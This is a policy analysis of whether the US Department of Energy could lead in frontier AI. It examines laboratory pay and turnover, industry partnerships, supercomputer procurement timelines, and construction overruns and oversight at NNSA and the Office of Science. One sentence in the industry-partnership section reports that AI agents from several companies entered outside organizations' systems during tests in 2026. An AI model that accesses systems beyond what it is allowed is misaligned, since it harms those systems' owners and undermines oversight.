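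All six contractors told GAO they had trouble competing on pay and benefits. One said it could match competitors' base salaries but could not offer the bonuses and stock options that private companies do. This is a particular handicap in AI, where stock in a fast-growing company can be worth more than the salary. Many weapons jobs also require a high-level security clearance, which only American citizens can get.

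Three of the six complained about how long NNSA took to approve changes to pay and benefits. If a change would raise costs or set a precedent for other sites, the contractor has to send a request to NNSA's human resources branch, and as many as nine other officials or offices may need to review it. One site, for example, had to ask permission to offer paid paternity leave. NNSA aims to decide within 60 days, but one contractor said an answer could take three to six months.

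GAO could not tell who was right, because NNSA did not formally track its review times. Part of the disagreement may be about when a review begins. NNSA counts from the official request, but contractors sometimes send it a draft or discuss the change with it first. GAO recommended that NNSA start tracking the reviews. NNSA agreed, but in April 2025 it was still considering which tools to use, and GAO lists the recommendation as open.

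Despite these complaints, the contractors generally filled their jobs. Six of the seven sites reached at least 93 percent of their planned staffing in every year that GAO examined, and most came close to 100 percent in most years. The seventh tracked hiring instead and exceeded its goal in 2022. Candidates accepted between 80 and 93 percent of job offers. Between 5.3 percent and just over 12 percent of employees left each year, about the same as in the federal government. That share rose in 2021 and 2022, when record numbers of Americans were quitting their jobs. NNSA then allowed a mid-year pay increase, and the share fell from more than 10 percent to about 8 percent in 2023. Departures were also falling across government and industry at the time, so the raise may not explain the whole decline.

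These results suggest that the laboratories can retain staff in general, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because contractors can revise their staffing plans during the year, and a plan for fewer hires is easier to meet. The results also don't show whether AI specialists leave, because the 55,000 workers include technicians, administrators and people who make weapons parts. If a laboratory lost half of a 40-person AI team, the site's total would hardly change. The audit leaves out Argonne and Oak Ridge, where much of DOE's open AI research takes place, and its staffing data end in 2022, just before ChatGPT made competition for AI researchers much more intense.

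The Federation of American Scientists covered a wider range of laboratories, interviewing current and former staff at seven of them, as well as operating contractors and recruiters. These interviewees also said the laboratories struggled to match industry salaries. Several called the laboratories a happy medium, with better pay than government and more security than industry. But new contract terms had weakened pensions over the previous decade, which removed one reason to stay for a whole career. Human resources staff also said they lacked money to recruit in emerging fields, including AI.

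Many of the people FAS interviewed thought that exciting research, freedom to pursue their own interests and good mentors could make up for some of these drawbacks. Some laboratories also let employees leave temporarily to work at a startup. FAS wants Congress to pay for such programs at every laboratory, since people who return bring back industry experience.

Lockwood is less hopeful. In his working notes on government and AI, he calls work-life balance a poor incentive, because highly motivated people will overwork anywhere and many technology companies offer balance too. He thinks unstable federal budgets drive people away. He mainly advises laboratories to plan for constant turnover and treat their AI jobs like postdoctoral posts, which researchers hold for a few years before moving to industry. But he also recommends sabbaticals and joint appointments, similar to what FAS proposes.

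Neither GAO nor FAS gives salaries or departure rates for AI researchers. Their interviews show that companies pay more, and the difference may well be largest for people who can train frontier models. DOE could answer much of this criticism by publishing how many AI specialists its contractors employ, what they earn and how many leave each year. High turnover would do more damage to a plan for training frontier models, which needs a large and experienced team, than to a materials project with five researchers.

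### Borrowing from industry

DOE's main reply is that it does not have to match the companies, because they will share what they have. Industry partners have pledged Genesis a combined $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other help, according to Wilkinson. AMD is paying part of Lux's cost, according to OLCF.

In 2024, Lockwood doubted that AI companies would want such partnerships. Older suppliers such as IBM made their money by helping customers, whereas OpenAI and its rivals wanted to change the world themselves and had plenty of money. He thought a modest government contract with a lot of paperwork would not tempt them. The pledges suggest he was too pessimistic. One reason may be that DOE can offer companies something in return, since members of the Genesis consortium get access to DOE's data, expertise and facilities, according to the Institute for Progress. Harriet Kung, then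 acting director of the Office of Science, said DOE wanted to give companies well-curated data to help them train and test new models.

Partnerships with companies are a good way to address the shortage of chips for scientific AI. But they do not justify DOE leadership in frontier AI, because a laboratory that depends on a company's chips and models cannot easily set the direction of either. Companies can also pause their contributions, as three cloud providers did with NAIRR.

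The government may still not want to leave some jobs to the companies. Lockwood believes "the ship has sailed" on a major government role in AI leadership but makes an exception for safety, security and trustworthiness. Oak Ridge already has a center for AI security research, which has built a tool called Lantern to study how attackers might manipulate AI systems. In 2026, AI agents from several companies entered outside organizations' systems during tests. These incidents are a good reason not to trust industry by default, but they do not show that DOE has the chips or staff to take over. The laboratories could more realistically respond by testing company models, which takes far less computing than training new ones.

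## How fast and how reliably the Energy Department builds

Even with more chips and better pay, DOE would not lead in frontier AI if its computers came online years after AI companies' machines. Its past supercomputers are a better guide to how it would do in AI than its worst construction projects, which are at nuclear sites.

### Waiting for Frontier

DOE asked companies to bid for the Frontier supercomputer in 2018, and the machine first appeared in the Top500 ranking in June 2022. DOE took about a year to choose a supplier and announced a contract with Cray and AMD in May 2019. The hardware did not arrive at Oak Ridge until the second half of 2021, mainly because AMD was still developing the chips. Engineers then spent months getting the machine to run reliably. It opened fully to scientists in April 2023, five years after DOE asked for bids.

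DOE therefore spent more time waiting for new chips than choosing a supplier or installing the machine. A buyer that orders early can influence the design and get more computing for its money. Lockwood, who thinks DOE should buy faster, accepts that the AI industry's approach costs more for the same performance. AI companies pay the extra because they expect to gain more from having the machine sooner.

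Lockwood considers two alternatives to DOE's plan for Frontier. If DOE had insisted on a smaller machine by 2020, scientists would have had two more years of use. If it had started the purchase in 2020 and still aimed for 2022, it could have chosen chips that were closer to production, with less risk of expensive changes to the order. He doesn't estimate the costs or benefits of either plan, but the later start is more persuasive because scientists would not have had to wait any longer.

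Aurora, at Argonne, took much longer than Frontier. DOE and Intel announced it in 2015 for delivery in 2018, then replaced the design with a far more powerful one due in 2021. Intel delivered the chips late, which is a risk for any laboratory that orders chips years ahead. Argonne did not open the machine to researchers until January 2025.

DOE has moved faster with Lux, a small machine that uses chips AMD was already selling, which is close to what Lockwood recommended. DOE and AMD announced Lux in October 2025 and expected to have it running in about six months. It was running by November 2026, which may have been later than planned but was still much quicker than Frontier. Discovery, the larger machine in the same deal, uses a newer chip and is not due to open until 2029. DOE can evidently buy an AI cluster fairly quickly when it accepts existing hardware, but it has not yet done so at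 anything close to a frontier company's scale.

### How industry compares

In one of two comparisons with companies, Lockwood notes that Oak Ridge took four years to go from Summit to the much faster Frontier, while Microsoft made the same jump in computing power in less than two. This is a reasonable comparison of how often each organization upgrades, but not of how long either took to build a machine. A company that buys new chips every year will make the jump sooner even if each purchase takes just as long.

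He also writes that xAI and Nvidia deployed a computer in Frontier's class in "less than three weeks". That period runs from the arrival of the first rack of equipment to the first computing job. It isn't comparable to Frontier's four years because it leaves out finding a site, arranging power and ordering chips. The nearest equivalent for Frontier is the several months between the arrival of its hardware and its first ranking.

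A fairer figure for xAI is 122 days, which it and Nvidia reported for the whole construction project in a former Memphis factory. Even that excludes the years Nvidia spent developing the chips, whereas Frontier's timetable includes much of AMD's development work. Industry is still clearly faster, but by less than the three-week figure suggests.

Lockwood says DOE's slower pace reflects different priorities and does not prove that it cannot move quickly. He blames part of the delay on long reviews before large purchases. He also thinks DOE's requirements discourage suppliers. A company bidding for a DOE supercomputer may have to answer dozens of pages of technical requirements and price hardware that is not yet on any credible product plan. An AI startup might ask only for enough computing to train a certain model by a certain date, and go elsewhere if the supplier cannot provide it. DOE could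 copy some of this by setting fewer requirements and buying later. The startup's freedom to go elsewhere would be harder to copy, since the department spends public money under federal purchasing rules.

### Overruns at the weapons sites

The most alarming figures about DOE construction come from NNSA. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026) covers 28 major projects, each expected to cost at least $100 million and together more than $30 billion. Sixteen have a cost baseline, the approved estimate against which GAO measures overruns. Between 2023 and June 2025, the combined overrun on those 16 projects rose from $2.1 billion to $4.8 billion, and their combined delay rose from 9 years to 30, an average of just under two years per project.

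GAO attributes about 80 percent of the overrun and 40 percent of the delay to two buildings of the Uranium Processing Facility at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee. Combined, they account for around $3.8 billion and 12 years, or about six years per building. The budget increases in the Department of Energy's *Office of Project Management Project Dashboard* (2026) add up to the same overrun. The main building's budget has gone from $4.7 billion to $7.45 billion, and the other's from $1.18 billion to $2.25 billion.

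The remaining 14 projects account for about $1 billion in overruns and 18 years of delay. Seven of them have exceeded, or are expected to exceed, their original baselines by more than 20 percent. With the two uranium buildings, the total is nine of 16, so NNSA's problems go well beyond one bad project.

Whether these overruns matter for AI depends on their causes. GAO found that they often involved poor project management by the operating contractors, poor work by their suppliers, or higher prices for equipment and materials. Any of these could affect a data center. But a data center is a more ordinary building than a uranium plant, which has to handle dangerous material safely, often with equipment that nobody else makes, and companies routinely install data center hardware.

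Some of NNSA's simpler projects have gone badly too. The Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Q3 Metrics Report* (2026) shows that a project to reduce the size of the high-security area at Y-12, a uranium plant, cost $252.8 million, 58 percent more than its baseline. But Lawrence Livermore finished a digital infrastructure project on time for $74.8 million, about 7 percent under its baseline. The Livermore project is probably closer to an AI project than anything at Y-12, though it is far too small to show that NNSA could build a frontier data center.

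### The Office of Science's better record

The Office of Science has done much better. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2008) examined 42 of the office's projects from fiscal years 2003 to 2007. Of the 27 that were complete, 24 had met their cost targets and 21 had finished on time, counting overruns of up to 10 percent as on target.

DOE officials gave much of the credit to frequent independent reviews. Department rules at the time required one or two internal reviews over a project's life, but the Office of Science held as many as 17. Panels of up to 30 experts from other sites looked for problems such as unrealistic cost estimates or difficult purchases. The office's leaders had also made clear that a troubled project would not normally get more money.

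The office sometimes met its targets by building less. The team behind the Spallation Neutron Source at Oak Ridge stayed within budget by cutting five of the ten scientific instruments it had planned. DOE's inspector general and the Office of Science disagreed about whether the cuts harmed the project's technical goals, partly because those goals were vague. DOE could hide an AI project's failure in the same way if it promised a "world-class" computer without saying how much computing scientists would get.

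In 1990, GAO put DOE's contract management on its High-Risk List, which identifies federal activities especially vulnerable to waste, fraud, abuse or mismanagement. It removed the Office of Science in 2009 because of that office's record, but kept NNSA and the Office of Environmental Management, which handles nuclear cleanup. According to GAO's *Department of Energy's Contract and Project Management*, it narrowed the listing again in 2013, to those two offices' contracts and their projects of $750 million or more. GAO's *DOE Project Streamlining*, from July 2026, still describes both offices as high-risk. The listing doesn't cover supercomputer projects at Oak Ridge, because that laboratory belongs to the Office of Science.

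The Office of Science also outperforms the department as a whole in newer figures. DOE counts a project as a success if it delivers its original scope for no more than 10 percent over its cost baseline. Across the department, 17 of 24 projects (71 percent) in fiscal years 2024 to 2026 met or were on course to meet that test, below the target of 90 percent. All six Office of Science projects passed, including an $815 million upgrade to Argonne's X-ray source that finished on budget. One of the six, an X-ray laser at SLAC in California, was late.

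In its August 2026 dashboard of projects still under way, DOE rated 17 of the 20 Office of Science projects green, meaning that it expects them to meet their baselines. These ratings can mislead because DOE judges a project against its current baseline, which may be much higher than the original. In April, DOE rated a $590 million upgrade to Berkeley's Advanced Light Source red. By August, the upgrade's budget was $979 million and its rating was green. Both uranium buildings at Y-12 are also rated green.

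Comparing current budgets with the original ones gives a better picture:

| | Office of Science | NNSA |
|---|---|---|
| Projects from fiscal 2024–26 that passed DOE's cost and scope test | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Active projects, August 2026 | 20 | 21 |
| Active projects more than 10 percent over their original budget | 3 | 8 |
| Active projects rated red | 1 | 2 |

The Office of Science still has the better record, though it is less impressive than the green ratings suggest. None of its 20 active projects on the dashboard is a supercomputer; most are particle accelerators, experiments, buildings or utilities. They are good evidence that the office can manage complicated construction, but not that it can build as fast as an AI company. A supplier can also delay a machine like Aurora by years, however well the laboratory manages construction.

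Moving the work to NSF would not guarantee better results. GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2026) reports continuing delays at some of NSF's 21 research infrastructure projects.

### Fewer reviews and fewer reviewers

Energy Secretary Chris Wright tried to speed up construction in March 2025 with a memorandum on Order 413.3B, DOE's rules for projects that cost more than $50 million. Under the order, a senior official has to approve a project at several checkpoints, called critical decisions, including one that sets the cost and schedule baseline and one that allows construction to start. Independent experts review the design, costs and schedule before many of these decisions. Projects of $100 million or more also have a peer review at least once a year during construction.

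Wright wanted DOE to let less senior people approve projects of up to $300 million. For projects between $300 million and $1 billion, he wanted independent reviews only at specific checkpoints, instead of requiring peer reviews every year. The memorandum did not change the review requirements for projects above $1 billion. A computer large enough to train frontier AI would probably cost more than that, so these changes would do little to speed up building one.

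DOE had put its revision of the order on hold by March 2026, but some offices had already acted. The Office of Science has been generally exempt from the order since 2011, though its officials say they follow its principles. In April 2025 the office gave laboratory directors authority to approve critical decisions on 20 projects at nine laboratories, including NERSC-10, a $150 million supercomputer project at Berkeley. The directors work for the operating contractors, so contractors now give approvals that federal officials used to give. NNSA refused to delegate this authority because its lawyers advised that these approvals are a government function that contractors cannot take over.

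Office of Science officials told GAO that a second approval in Washington added little because the directors were already reviewing the same documents. They also said that fewer reviews of healthy projects would free experts to help troubled ones. Both arguments are sensible, but the officials had no estimate of how much time or money the changes would save.

GAO is concerned that fewer reviews could leave DOE with less reliable estimates and let problems grow unnoticed. NNSA's investigation of the Uranium Processing Facility found that weak oversight of the contractor and unreliable data had contributed to the agency's late discovery of the overruns. The Office of Science has more to lose than most DOE offices, because GAO had linked its good record to frequent reviews. After the 2008 audit, GAO urged DOE to consider those practices for its other offices, and DOE's 2010 version of Order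 413.3B updated the review requirements that Wright's memorandum would now loosen.

It is too early to tell whether the new approach works. DOE has agreed to compare streamlined projects with similar traditional ones by September 2027. It will have to choose the comparison carefully. The Office of Science kept some projects out of the directors' hands because they had performance problems, short-staffed laboratories or nuclear hazards, so the streamlined group could look better because it started with easier projects. Even so, one of the 20 streamlined projects, a plasma experiment at Oak Ridge, is now the only Office of Science project with a red rating. That does not prove the director's new powers caused the trouble, but outside reviewers might help with a project like this.

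DOE also has fewer reviewers. In 2021 it created the Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations to manage $27 billion for projects such as hydrogen plants and advanced reactors. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2026) reports that the office's staff fell from 285 to about 40 between January and June 2025, and that the office lost everyone who carried out independent assessments. By November it had committed more than $18 billion to about 100 projects, though DOE had marked 35 of them for termination.

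These demonstrations are far removed from AI, but the department has also lost staff who oversee its other projects. The Office of Project Management, which agreed to take over the independent assessments, lost about 60 percent of its staff in 2025. It is also responsible for Order 413.3B and monitors projects across DOE. In the department's figures for the June quarter of 2026, only 32 of 51 projects under construction had a federal project director with the required level of certification. Eight of the other 19 were Office of Science projects.

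Hiring has started to recover but still lags departures. The EFI Foundation's *Is DOE Open for Business?* counted 141 federal hires and 288 departures in DOE's science and energy innovation offices in the first quarter of 2026. Losing reviewers while giving contractors more control is riskier than either change alone. To build AI data centers quickly, the department would need experienced federal staff to notice when a contractor was falling behind.

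### Twenty-six goals and 297 projects

Genesis adds a different delivery problem, because DOE has set so many goals for it that it is hard to say what would count as finishing. The Institute for Progress contrasts its 26 challenges with the Manhattan Project's single goal, and points out that DOE's call for proposals listed 21 priority areas that only partly matched those challenges.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project is a little unfair, since a research program can reasonably support many fields at once. The criticism is strongest where a challenge has no measurable result. One of the nuclear energy challenges aims to develop reactors at least twice as fast and cut their operating costs by more than half. Congress could check in a few years whether DOE had met those targets, which it could not do for a general promise to speed up discovery.

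The institute wrote before DOE made its first awards for the challenges, and the department has since moved quickly. It invited applications in March 2026, announced the first winners in July and had chosen 297 projects by October. It gave the 12 larger projects in the October round a total of $159 million, or about $13 million each. One of these, led by the company Commonwealth Fusion Systems, will build a computer model of a fusion device so that engineers can test ways of running it.

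DOE took four months to go from invitation to first awards, which is fast for a federal research program and weakens the claim that it cannot move quickly. But awarding grants is much easier than building a data center, and the number of projects does not show whether the research works. Small teams have nine months to test their ideas, so those chosen in July are unlikely to finish before spring 2027.
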